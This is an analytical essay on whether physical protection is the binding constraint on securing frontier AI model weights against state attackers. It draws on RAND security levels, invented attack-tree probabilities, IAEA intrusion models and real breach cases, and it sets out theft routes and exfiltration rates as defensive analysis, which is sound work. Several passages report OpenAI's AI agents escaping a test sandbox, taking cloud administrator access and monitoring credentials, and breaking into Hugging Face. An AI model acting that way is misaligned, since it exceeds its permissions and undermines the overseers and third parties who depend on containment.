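# Is physical protection the binding constraint on securing AI model weights against states?

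## What are model weights, who might steal them, and what counts as physical protection?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Anyone with the weights, the model's architecture (which specifies how those numbers combine) and suitable chips can run a copy of the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their most capable models, known as frontier models. To steal them, a foreign state could hack into the developer's network, recruit one of the developer's employees, tamper with equipment before it arrives, or get its own people or devices close to the machines. Security specialists disagree about how much guards, walls and shielding around a data center would help to stop such a state.

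### Why a copy is worth stealing

The research organization RAND (2024) supplied most of the vocabulary for this debate in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report focuses on weights because they are the product of the computing, data and engineering that make a model expensive to build. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison, and RAND put the cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief would also need the model's architecture, but that is much harder to keep secret because many more employees have to know it, an engineer can memorize it, and an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights.

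Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, points out that whoever steals the weights can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release. The developer cannot see what the stolen copy is doing or cut off a user who abuses it.

Frontier model weights are large files. RAND estimated GPT-4's weights at terabytes and expected those of later models to be much larger. Their size helps the defender a little, since an unexplained transfer of several terabytes is easier to notice than a leaked memo. But a connection running at one gigabit per second moves a terabyte in a little over two hours, and a pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes.

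Physical protection is only useful for something that stays in one place. Weights can in principle be kept in one place, unlike an AI company's other major secret, its research know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, that know-how sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, while a developer can gather its weights onto secured servers.

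In practice, model weights are often stored in several places. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect them: the cluster that trains the model, the research environment where staff adapt and study it, the company's internal deployment, the servers that handle paying customers' requests, and machines belonging to outside organizations that run the model themselves. There are also backups and forgotten duplicates, and RAND treats less secure extra copies as a separate line of attack. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops, which physical security at the training campus would not protect if they were taken home.

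### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It pairs each category with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop attackers in that category.

| Attacker category | Roughly comparable to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
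| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

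The dispute over physical protection concerns OC5, the state-level attacker. In RAND's definition, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full, an OC5 operation has a thousand people with skills years ahead of anything public, in human intelligence and physical operations as well as hacking. They draw on infrastructure and access their state has built up over decades, and on powers such as legal cover and the interception of communications. Even the strongest states run only a handful of these operations, but they can mount more than a hundred a year at the OC4 level. The dispute is therefore about what happens if a frontier model becomes one of the few things a great power wants most.

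An attacker of that size can try several routes at once. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how such a campaign might run. Hackers would probe the network while recruiters approached employees, a logistics team tampered with hardware on its way to the site, and other specialists studied the building's power use and radio emissions. A physical break-in would be the last resort. The budget figure also understates the threat. RAND notes that a state has usually paid for its tools already and can reuse them, so another operation costs it much less than the same operation would cost a newcomer.

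RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations, which is well short of a guarantee. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts also disagreed about what SL5 requires. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The list of SL5 measures is therefore an informed estimate that nobody has tested against an OC5 attacker.

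Developers are some way below it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, some commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is the aim of SL3, while others have made no public security commitment. It also cites research indicating that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working toward SL5, personally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some much further behind. Companies have had a year and a half to improve since then. But Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents used an unknown software flaw to get out of a locked-down internal test environment, which does not reassure me about the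 company's ability to isolate its systems.

### Three meanings of physical security

Much of the argument goes astray because people use "physical security" for three different jobs.

One kind of physical protection keeps outsiders away from the machines with fences, guards, locked doors and thick walls. It also includes shielding, which stops someone outside the walls from picking up the faint signals that working computers give off. These measures are meant to counter attacks that include slipping past the entry controls, an armed break-in and, at the extreme end of RAND's list, a military takeover of the site.

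Physical protection also includes controlling what authorized people and devices do once they are inside. A valid badge gets a technician through the perimeter, so security then depends on whether someone accompanies the technician, whether phones and drives stay at the door, and whether staff regularly inspect the equipment for objects that should not be there. Such objects can be small and cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

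The last kind of protection defends the hardware against someone who has already reached it. Examples include tamper-resistant casings and confidential computing, a set of processor features that keep data encrypted in memory so that users don't have to trust the machine's operator with it. These protections are built into the chip and the server, so they would stay in place if the hardware moved to another building.

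The dispute is over whether to turn ordinary commercial data centers, on campuses full of servers, into something resembling intelligence facilities, which would be expensive. Almost nobody argues against basic locks and guards, and RAND already expects a guarded data center with restricted entry at SL2, a level most companies could reach. The additional spending would mostly go toward keeping outsiders away, so someone can doubt its value and still want strict supervision of technicians and better chips.

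### The two positions

On one view, heavy physical hardening adds little security because a capable state has easier ways in. It can hack the systems from another continent, recruit an employee who already has a badge, or compromise a component before it is delivered. AI Frontiers comes close to saying this when it remarks that the leakiest part of a security project is the people inside and never the architecture. More often, specialists imply it by what they prioritize. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) names eight urgent priorities for developers, including gathering the weights onto a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, hardening the software through which staff use the model, running insider threat programs and adopting confidential computing. Stronger perimeters are not among the eight. That omission gives the view some support,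 but less than it seems to, because the list covers measures that developers had not yet fully put in place and could mostly manage within about a year. Guards may be missing from it because data centers already had them.

On the other view, physical access undermines every other control. Someone who can touch a server, or sit near it with the right receiver, may be able to bypass passwords, network rules and monitoring, and intelligence agencies have long experience of getting people and devices close to their targets. AI Frontiers also makes this case. It calls purpose-built, fortress-like data centers the most straightforward way to secure weights, and models them on the SCIF, the type of sealed facility where the US government handles highly classified material. Nevo and colleagues support part of this view. They call for significantly more guarding at SL5 than at SL4, and warn that extra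 investment against hacking does not make up for gaps in defenses against unauthorized physical access or human spies. Thiergart also counts physical security among the components that have to go right for SL5.

These people disagree less than the two positions suggest. Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not put a whole company inside a SCIF, since most work at an AI developer does not require direct access to the full weights. The strict rules would apply to small groups. Nevo and colleagues do say that physical protection is necessary, but it could be necessary without being the binding constraint. A protection is the binding constraint if improving it would now reduce the risk of theft, while improving the others would change little.

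Expert opinion does not settle the matter. RAND interviewed 32 specialists and found that they largely agreed about how feasible the familiar digital attacks are. Their answers varied widely on physical access, supply-chain attacks, human intelligence and the interception of stray signals, and they diverged most about the strongest attackers. They did tend to agree that insiders are a significant source of risk. (The later report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues goes further and finds that human intelligence dominated its experts' concerns. But those experts were discussing research know-how, which a person can give away over dinner. Nobody can recite a terabyte.)

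### The public record on weight theft

The public record of weight thefts cannot yet decide between the positions, because it contained no confirmed case as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. RAND does list one permanent leak of a model that ranked among the best of its day, and a second leak that may also qualify. Its examples are a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, reported in January 2024. RAND links neither leak to a state.

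The closest thing to a theft reported since then appears to be a pair of intrusions in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that the company's investigation found the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the company's notice, specifies unfinished model weights. If the intruders copied them, it is no longer strictly true that nobody has publicly documented a theft of weights. Fireworks is not a frontier developer, however, and the statement still seems to hold for frontier developers' finished weights.

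Neither intrusion, as reported, involved anyone entering a building. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) explains that the attackers first used stolen internal credentials and later came in through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Investigators attributed the first intrusion to a financially motivated criminal group. Such criminals would be expected to work remotely however good the physical security was, so the case is weak evidence of what a state with a thousand people and several years would do.

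States and companies can also gain a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training another model to imitate its answers. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six China-based AI firms had run large-scale distillation campaigns against American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). These campaigns show how much rivals want the capabilities, but the weights never leave the developer's servers, and no physical measure would affect distillation.

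The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that states have not tried, or have not succeeded. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, and sophisticated intruders usually go undiscovered for years. Evidence on how a state would steal weights has to come from breaches of other well-defended targets. RAND's list of severe breaches includes US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear program, Google and Microsoft.

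## How can one tell which protection limits security?

In optimization, the mathematics of getting the most out of limited means, a constraint is binding if loosening it would improve the result. A workshop with 100 wheels and 20 frames can build 20 bicycles. It could build more if it had more frames, but not if it only had more wheels, so frames are the binding constraint. With 40 more frames, it could build 50 bicycles before running out of wheels, and wheels would become the binding constraint.

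Theft of model weights can work in the same way. A developer wants the lowest chance of losing the weights that its budget and tolerance for inconvenience allow. Whether physical protection is the binding constraint depends on the developer's other defenses, and the answer can change as they improve. It could also differ between a company whose staff keep weights on laptops and one that has cut its servers off from the internet.

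Security engineers often lay out an attacker's options as an attack tree. The goal, here a usable copy of the weights, goes at the top, and the alternative routes to it go below, joined by "or" because any one is enough. Each route breaks down into steps joined by "and" because all of them have to work. A hacker, for example, has to get into the network, reach a system that can read the weights, and move several terabytes out before anyone stops the transfer. If each step has an 80% chance of working once the previous one has worked, the whole route succeeds about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

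RAND notes that different kinds of attack can often act as independent paths to the weights, which is what the "or" branches represent. A developer could do everything else well and still have its weights stolen through one forgotten copy. But protections do not correspond one-to-one with routes. A limit on how fast data can leave the secured systems hinders both a hacker and a bribed employee, whereas a stronger fence hinders neither.

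### Attackers who pick the best route, and attackers who try them all

Let p be the chance that a route succeeds against a developer's current defenses. In the example below, p is 0.5 for remote hacking, 0.3 for an insider, 0.2 for tampered equipment and 0.1 for physical intrusion. All the numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic, and nobody knows the real ones.

An attacker who understands the defenses and commits to the most promising route succeeds with a probability equal to the largest p, which is 0.5 for hacking. Completely closing the physical route or the insider route would not change this. Only better defenses against hacking would help, and only until the chance of a successful hack fell to 0.3, when the insider route would become the limit. Economists call this a weakest-link problem.

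Nuclear plants already use this reasoning for their buildings. The International Atomic Energy Agency's handbook *Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies for Regulated Facilities* (2019) describes a sample facility with five layers of protection and two to four ways through each, which makes 144 possible paths to the target. Analysts estimate the chance of intercepting an intruder on each path and rate the whole facility by the worst one. In the handbook's illustration, the worst path scores 0.4, so the facility does too, however good the other 143 are. Once the operator strengthens that path, a different one becomes the worst.

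A state with a thousand people does not have to choose. If it tries every route, and success on one is independent of success on the others, the developer keeps its weights only if all the routes fail:

risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

With the example's numbers, that gives 1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.748. Closing the physical route lowers it to 0.72, a small reduction for the expense of a fortified campus. Suppose the developer first cuts the probability for each of the other three routes to 0.05 and leaves physical protection unchanged.

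| Invented example | Weak defenses elsewhere | Strong defenses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Remote hacking | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Insider | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Tampered equipment | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Physical intrusion | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Risk if the attacker picks the best route | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The same with the physical route closed | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Risk if the attacker tries every route | 0.748 | 0.228 |
| The same with the physical route closed | 0.72 | 0.143 |

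Closing the physical route now reduces the chance of theft by 0.086 instead of 0.028, about three times as much, although nothing about the building has changed. This reduction always equals the chance that the physical route works and every other route fails. As long as hackers get in half the time, most of the break-ins that a fence prevents would have been unnecessary, because another route would have worked.

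With strong defenses elsewhere, physical intrusion is the best single route to close, but closing one of the 0.05 routes would still lower the risk from 0.228 to 0.188. A developer that wanted to get below 0.2 could close the physical route, or it could cut each of the other three from 0.05 to 0.02, which would leave 0.153. The choice would then depend on cost. Under the "try everything" formula, there may be no single binding constraint, and protections may differ only in how much they reduce risk for the money.

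RAND warns that more investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. By the same arithmetic, if a physical attack has a 0.1 chance of succeeding, a developer cannot get its overall risk below 0.1, however good its other defenses are. The warning therefore holds for anyone who wants to be very safe, but it is much less useful for deciding where to spend the next dollar. In the weakly defended case, halving the chance of a successful hack would cut the risk from 0.748 to 0.622, far more than a perfect perimeter would.

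Real routes are not independent. Success on one usually goes with success on another, because a very skilled attacker tends to be good at everything and a careless developer tends to be careless everywhere. The true risk then lies between the results of the two formulas, from 0.5 to 0.748 in the weak case and from 0.1 to 0.228 in the strong one. But a failed attempt can alert the developer, so a cautious attacker might hold back a noisy route.

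There are also routes that nobody has listed. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, says that computer systems have millions of components, that their owners have never heard of about 98% of them, and that a great many could break the owners' security assumptions. Twenty unknown routes with a 1% chance each would add up to a risk of 0.18, more than the known physical route in the example. The best defense against many unlikely routes is a protection that covers many routes at once. If a limit on outgoing data halved both the hacker's and the insider's chances in the weak case, overall risk would fall to 0.541, close to the 0.496 the developer would get by ruling out hacking altogether.

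### When a visit makes the hack easier

Physical access can aid hacking as well as be an alternative to it. Instead of carrying out the weights, an intruder may only need to leave a small device that gives hackers a connection they could not otherwise get. Intelligence agencies have used close access this way when they could not get in from a distance.

Suppose that hackers have a 0.05 chance on their own and a 0.4 chance with the help of a planted device, and that the state has a 30% chance of planting one. The chance of a successful hack is then:

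(0.3 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.05) = 0.155

The possibility of a planted device has tripled the risk from hacking. Scoring each route separately would miss this, because the device never steals anything by itself. Physical intrusion could have no chance of yielding the weights directly and still matter a great deal. If insiders and tampered equipment each add an independent risk of 0.05, total risk is 0.237 if a planted device is possible and 0.143 if it is not.

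The increase in attackers' chance of success equals the chance of planting a device multiplied by how much the device helps. At a poorly defended company, it may help very little. If hackers already succeed 50% of the time and a device would raise that to 60%, a 30% chance of planting one adds only 3 percentage points. Better network security therefore makes physical protection more valuable, because physical intrusion becomes a larger share of the remaining risk and attackers gain more from a device inside.

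It also matters who plants the device. Suppose people with valid badges, such as a recruited technician, account for 25 points of the 30%, and outsiders who break in account for the other 5. A perimeter that stopped every outsider would lower the chance of a successful hack from 0.155 to 0.138, while supervision that stopped every badge holder would lower it to 0.068. Physical protection would then be a binding constraint, but a better perimeter would do little to relieve it, so the argument needs to distinguish keeping outsiders out from controlling what authorized people do. If the proportions were reversed, the perimeter would matter more than supervision.

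A hacker can also make a break-in easier by taking over the badge system, and an employee can do so by telling a burglar where the cameras are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that real campaigns typically combine techniques from different categories, in sequence or in parallel. An estimate of any one route therefore has to include how much it helps the others.

### Measuring protection against a break-in

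For one part of the problem there is an established way to calculate the numbers. The IAEA handbook rates a guarded facility by multiplying two probabilities:

system effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization

Interruption means that guards reach the intruders before they finish, and neutralization means that the guards then defeat them. The method compares the time the intruders need to finish with the time the guards need to arrive, so an alarm only counts if it sounds while the guards still have time to arrive.

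In the handbook's example, thieves need three minutes to break into a research site, take nuclear material and escape. They spend 12 seconds on the fence, 12 crossing the grounds and 48 on the building's outer door. The chances of detecting them at these points are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Once they are through the outer door they need another 108 seconds, and the guards need 90: 30 to confirm the alarm and 60 to deploy. All three alarms are therefore in time. A further alarm on an inner door has a 0.5 chance of detecting the thieves, but by then only 72 seconds remain and the guards would arrive too late. The thieves avoid interruption only if all three timely alarms miss them:

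probability of interruption = 1 − (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.968

If the guards win 90% of the resulting fights (an invented figure, because the example stops at interruption), the system is about 87% effective, and a forced entry succeeds about 13% of the time. The 13% belongs in the risk model as the chance of a break-in.

The calculation is also a useful check on spending. Another 20 seconds of delay beyond the inner door would make the alarm there timely, but would raise the probability of interruption only from 0.968 to 0.984, because the earlier alarms already detect nearly everyone in time. Slow guards can make the whole system fail, because delaying attackers helps only if guards can reach them in time. In a variation on the example, attackers bomb a guard post as they cut the fence. Everyone on the site hears the explosion, but if the surviving guards are more than 167 seconds away, the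 probability of interruption is zero.

The method works well for forced entry but poorly for covert tampering. A technician with a badge opens doors without delay and sets off no alarm. The guards also have no deadline to meet, because a device the technician plants keeps working after the technician leaves. The IAEA handbook itself suggests assessing some scenarios without a timeline, such as an insider tampering with a reactor's safety equipment during a shutdown, which has no consequences until an emergency occurs.

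For a hidden device, what matters is the chance that someone finds it before it has served its purpose. Finding it weeks after it was planted may still be soon enough. If one inspection has a 30% chance of finding the device, five independent inspections have an 83% chance (again with invented numbers). But if the device is built to evade that kind of inspection, all five will miss it. A data center could therefore score very well on interruption and neutralization and still be an easy place to plant a device.

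### What RAND's experts scored

RAND made the main attempt to put numbers on all the ways of stealing weights. It interviewed 32 people: six national security officials who specialize in information security, six industry security experts, 14 senior people at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

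RAND scored 38 attack techniques, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories. It included a technique if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The experts then judged how feasible each technique was for each category of attacker. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for objections and held workshops where they could debate them. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the techniques, so some scores may rest on few opinions.

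A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. RAND gave these scores to OC5, the state-level attacker:

| Category | An example | OC5 scores, one per technique |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Exploiting a flaw the software's maker does not know about | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | Tricking staff into giving up a password | 5, 5, 5, 4 |
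| Supply chain attacks | Compromising equipment the company buys | 5, 5, 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finding a less secure copy of the weights | 5, 4, 3 |
| AI-specific attacks | Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software | 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Reaching a system with no outside connection | 5, 4, 3 |
| Unauthorized physical access | Slipping past entry controls | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 |
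| Undermining the access control system | Breaking its encryption | 4, 3, 3, 2 |

The table seems to support doubts about the value of physical protection. A state-level attacker scores 5 on every technique for running unauthorized code and for recruiting or coercing people. Of the seven physical techniques, it scores 5 on only two, evading entry controls and getting at devices kept elsewhere. It scores 4 on reaching the sensitive machines directly, planting portable devices and staging an armed break-in, 3 on defeating tamper protection, and 2 on a military takeover.

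But RAND asked its experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 security, the lowest of its five levels. The scores therefore describe how easily a superpower could steal from a poorly protected company. This is the weakly defended column of the worked example, where physical protection was bound to look unimportant. The scores don't rank the routes that would remain at SL5, after a developer had put strong defenses in place against all of them.

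Two features of the scoring make even the SL1 ranking unreliable. First, RAND counted a technique as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained, so the scores are not the chances of complete thefts and should not be used in the formulas above. Second, the experts made an exception to the SL1 assumption for techniques that defeat a particular defense, which they assumed was present. The 3 for defeating tamper protection therefore applies to a company with tamper-protected hardware, while the 5s for software attacks apply to a company with ordinary software security. Part of the difference between these scores comes from the different assumptions.

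Comparing attackers is more informative, because RAND assumed the same victim for all of them. Between OC4, a standard operation by a leading state agency, and OC5, six techniques rise by two points, and none of them is ordinary hacking. Two are physical, with evading entry controls going from 3 to 5 and an armed break-in from 2 to 4. Three involve people: placing a spy as a job candidate, pressuring the company through its investors or other organizations, and gaining access that the company itself approves. The sixth is reaching a system with no outside connection.

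That pattern is partly an artifact, since many hacking techniques already score 4 or 5 at OC4 and have little or no room to rise. Still, it suggests that a top-priority operation differs from a routine one mainly in what it can do with people and places. Four of the seven physical techniques also score 1 for every attacker up to and including criminal syndicates, and become feasible only for states. A developer that has prepared only for criminals has therefore had little reason to defend against those four. The scores are modest evidence that physical protection matters more at SL5 than at lower levels, and they probably can't support a stronger conclusion.

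### Agreement on the list, disagreement on the priorities

RAND used the scores mainly to decide which protections belong at which security level. RAND placed each protection in the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on the technique it counters, meaning a success rate above 20%, and then adjusted the lists with the experts' help. This threshold produces a checklist that includes a protection whether the technique it counters has a 25% or a 95% chance of success.

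That may help explain the report's finding that experts agreed more about which measures to include at each level than about which measures add the most security. The SL5 list therefore doesn't prove that physical protection is the binding constraint. It shows that experts would include guards and inspections, but not how much security each measure adds.

Experts often disagreed about large effects. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure if more than a few dozen people have access to them, while others thought that cutting access so far was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Some called limits on how fast data can leave the secured systems incredibly useful, while others said they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. In the worked example, such a limit helped almost as much as ruling out hacking, so settling this disagreement would answer much of the question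 of what limits security. The most controversial measures were those that would most harm productivity and company culture.

The two points on which experts overwhelmingly agreed were the importance of sound basic security infrastructure, which lets a security team see and control what happens on its own systems, and confidential computing as a strategic next step. Neither has much to do with physical perimeters. But the experts were advising companies as they stood in 2024, when hacking was probably the easiest way in.

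The later RAND study, on research know-how, came closer to measuring what limits security than a score against a barely defended victim does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts to judge how feasible each attack was and how well defenders could counter it. They used the difference between the two, a "gap score", to identify where the draft security levels were too weak or too strong. But the results do not carry over directly to weights.

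It also found that experts disagreed by professional background. Some from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and rooms that block stray signals, were necessary or worth their cost. Experts from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. Each group may be recommending what it knows. But intelligence veterans have had access to cases that never became public, so their view should count for more on whether states carry out such operations. It should count for less on whether a company should pay for the countermeasures, because that also depends on how easily a state could still steal the weights in other ways.

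Some designers try to avoid the ranking problem. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, start from the losses that a developer cannot accept and ask what the data center must do, instead of listing threats and adding a control for each. They then remove every feature that the work does not require. Their design for an AI data center that a state might attack has fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, restricted physical inputs and as few people on site as possible. It would tolerate delays and run intermittently. They conclude that the usual approach of adding controls to general-purpose systems has limited potential.

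A design like that would largely settle which protection limits security. With no network to attack, a state would have to rely on the people and objects entering and leaving the facility, so controlling their movement would become one of the most important remaining protections. But few commercial developers could work that way today, because a model that answers millions of customers needs a connection to the outside world, which hackers can also try to use.

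## How could a state copy the weights without going near the building?

To steal weights over a network, an attacker must take over a device or account, use it to gain more powerful access, reach a system that can read the weights, and send the file out. Guards and fences affect none of these steps, because the attacker uses connections the developer installed for its own staff and customers.

### From a first foothold to the weights

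Intruders can start with a device that holds nothing valuable. RAND recounts that the intruders at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, started with an employee's personal computer and a flaw that had had a fix for more than two years. In Operation Aurora, hackers used deceptive emails to get at the trade secrets of Google and other American companies. Intruders have also infected the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security firm.

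States can also use zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. The most valuable are in software that nearly everyone runs, because one flaw then works against many targets. Over nine years, researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. RAND expects capable attackers to have several unreported flaws available at any time.

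Once inside the network, an intruder usually looks for credentials, such as passwords and the digital keys that programs use to log in to each other. Someone with valid credentials looks like an employee or an approved program. Encrypting the stored weights does not help much if the system decrypts them for anyone who logs in with those credentials.

OpenAI's AI agents escaped during hacking exercises in July 2026, and the incident shows how the steps fit together, although no state was involved. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents used a recently disclosed flaw to take full control of a machine, moved to connected systems, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. They also broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI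 models and data, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had warnings. In late May a team saw agents going online without permission, and on June 27 a monitoring tool alerted on-call staff, who let the test continue. The agents were trying to finish an exercise, not to steal a model. But a thief would also want administrator access to a developer's cloud, and the agents got that access at a company with a professional security team.

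### Why states like to work from home

Police can arrest someone inside a data center, but they can rarely reach a hacker working from a government office in another country. The hacker can route the attack through machines in several other countries, so the government behind it can deny involvement. A captured agent or a device found in a server is harder to explain away. A hacker can also try again the day after a failed attempt, which a burglar may not be able to do.

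States can also reuse tools they have already paid for, such as a flaw in the Chrome browser, which in RAND's example might cost $500,000 to find or buy. But each use risks exposing the flaw, and the software's maker will then fix it. An agency therefore has reason to save its best tools for important targets, which would presumably include frontier weights.

States conduct cyber operations on a large scale. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and testimony in which the FBI director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the AI policy think tank IAPS, Chinese state groups have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or even years.

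### What remote intruders have reached

Some of the best-documented operations used a software supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with a program that the victims will install. In the SolarWinds campaign, hackers whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to a Texas company's network-management software. Around 18,000 customers installed an infected update from March 2020 onward, and the hackers went further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, by the White House's count. The campaign was not discovered until that December.

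In 2023 a Chinese group forged logins with a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret that Microsoft's servers use to certify that someone has logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that the group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed the intrusion. When the board published its review in 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

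Someone using the name Jia Tan spent over two years helping to maintain XZ Utils, a small data-compression tool that many Linux systems include, and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor, a hidden way into the machines that ran it. About five weeks later, an engineer noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and exposed the backdoor before most systems had installed that version. Many specialists suspect a state, but nobody has established who Jia Tan was.

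These cases are strong evidence that states can get into well-defended organizations remotely, but much weaker evidence that they can get terabytes out. If the stolen State Department emails averaged 100 kilobytes each, they totaled 6 gigabytes, or 0.3% of a 2-terabyte weights file.

The intrusions that OpenAI has disclosed or the press has reported also did not reach the weights. In 2023 a hacker took details of the design of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum where employees discussed it, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. OpenAI judged that the hacker was acting alone and did not notify the authorities, as IAPS notes.

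In March 2026 attackers planted malicious code in Axios, a software library. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026) reports a suspected link to North Korea. An automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran the malicious version, and that process had access to the certificate that marks OpenAI's Mac apps as genuine. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says the company found no evidence of damage to its systems or intellectual property. The suspected group is known mainly for stealing cryptocurrency, according to SecurityWeek, so it may have had no interest in weights.

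A similar attack succeeded weeks later. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that another poisoned library infected two employees' devices. The attackers used them to reach some internal code repositories and take credentials. OpenAI had started rolling out protections after the Axios incident, but those two devices did not have them yet. OpenAI again found no evidence that the attackers had reached its intellectual property, though this is less reassuring about a state, which would try to erase its tracks, than about opportunistic thieves.

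### AI-assisted hacking and the case for networks first

AI agents can now carry out much of a remote attack on their own. OpenAI's agents found their own way into two companies' systems, and Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios. These incidents do not show how often attackers use AI, or how much it helps them.

Automated hacking probably helps criminals more than it helps a state-level attacker, which could already find unknown flaws and hire people to exploit them. But a state could use AI to target every employee and supplier at once, and AI has not given physical intruders comparable help. In the worked example, a higher chance of remote theft made physical protection less valuable, so AI-assisted hacking strengthens the case for spending on networks first.

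That could change, because frontier developers can use their best models to find flaws in their own software before anyone else has access to those models. But attackers can exploit a flaw until someone fixes it, so developers have to pay for repairs as well as for tools that find flaws.

Specialists' stated priorities lean the same way. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most. Confidential computing ranked fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth, while guards and walls did not make the top ten. But neither did network isolation, and the survey covered AI security in general, not just theft of weights. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers.

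Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, contains the most detailed public forecast of a theft. Dean expected AI systems at the end of 2026 to complete half of the hacking tasks that take a team of five top professionals five hours. In the scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027. Dean also cites a poll from a November 2024 AI security workshop, in which 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030, and two disagreed. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried than most, and the poll did not cover how the state would do it.

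In a forecast, Dean says the main difficulty in protecting weights against criminals and insiders is restricting the fast internet connections out of data centers.

### Moving terabytes out

The time it takes to steal a file over a network is the file's size divided by the connection's speed. A two-terabyte file is 16 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 100 kilobits per second it takes 160 million seconds, or about five years, and by then the model would be obsolete.

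Dean expected frontier models to reach 8 terabytes by December 2026 and counts weights as secure if an attacker cannot steal them within two months. Moving 8 terabytes in two months takes about 12 megabits per second, roughly as much as two or three high-definition video streams. That much extra traffic could easily go unnoticed at a busy site.

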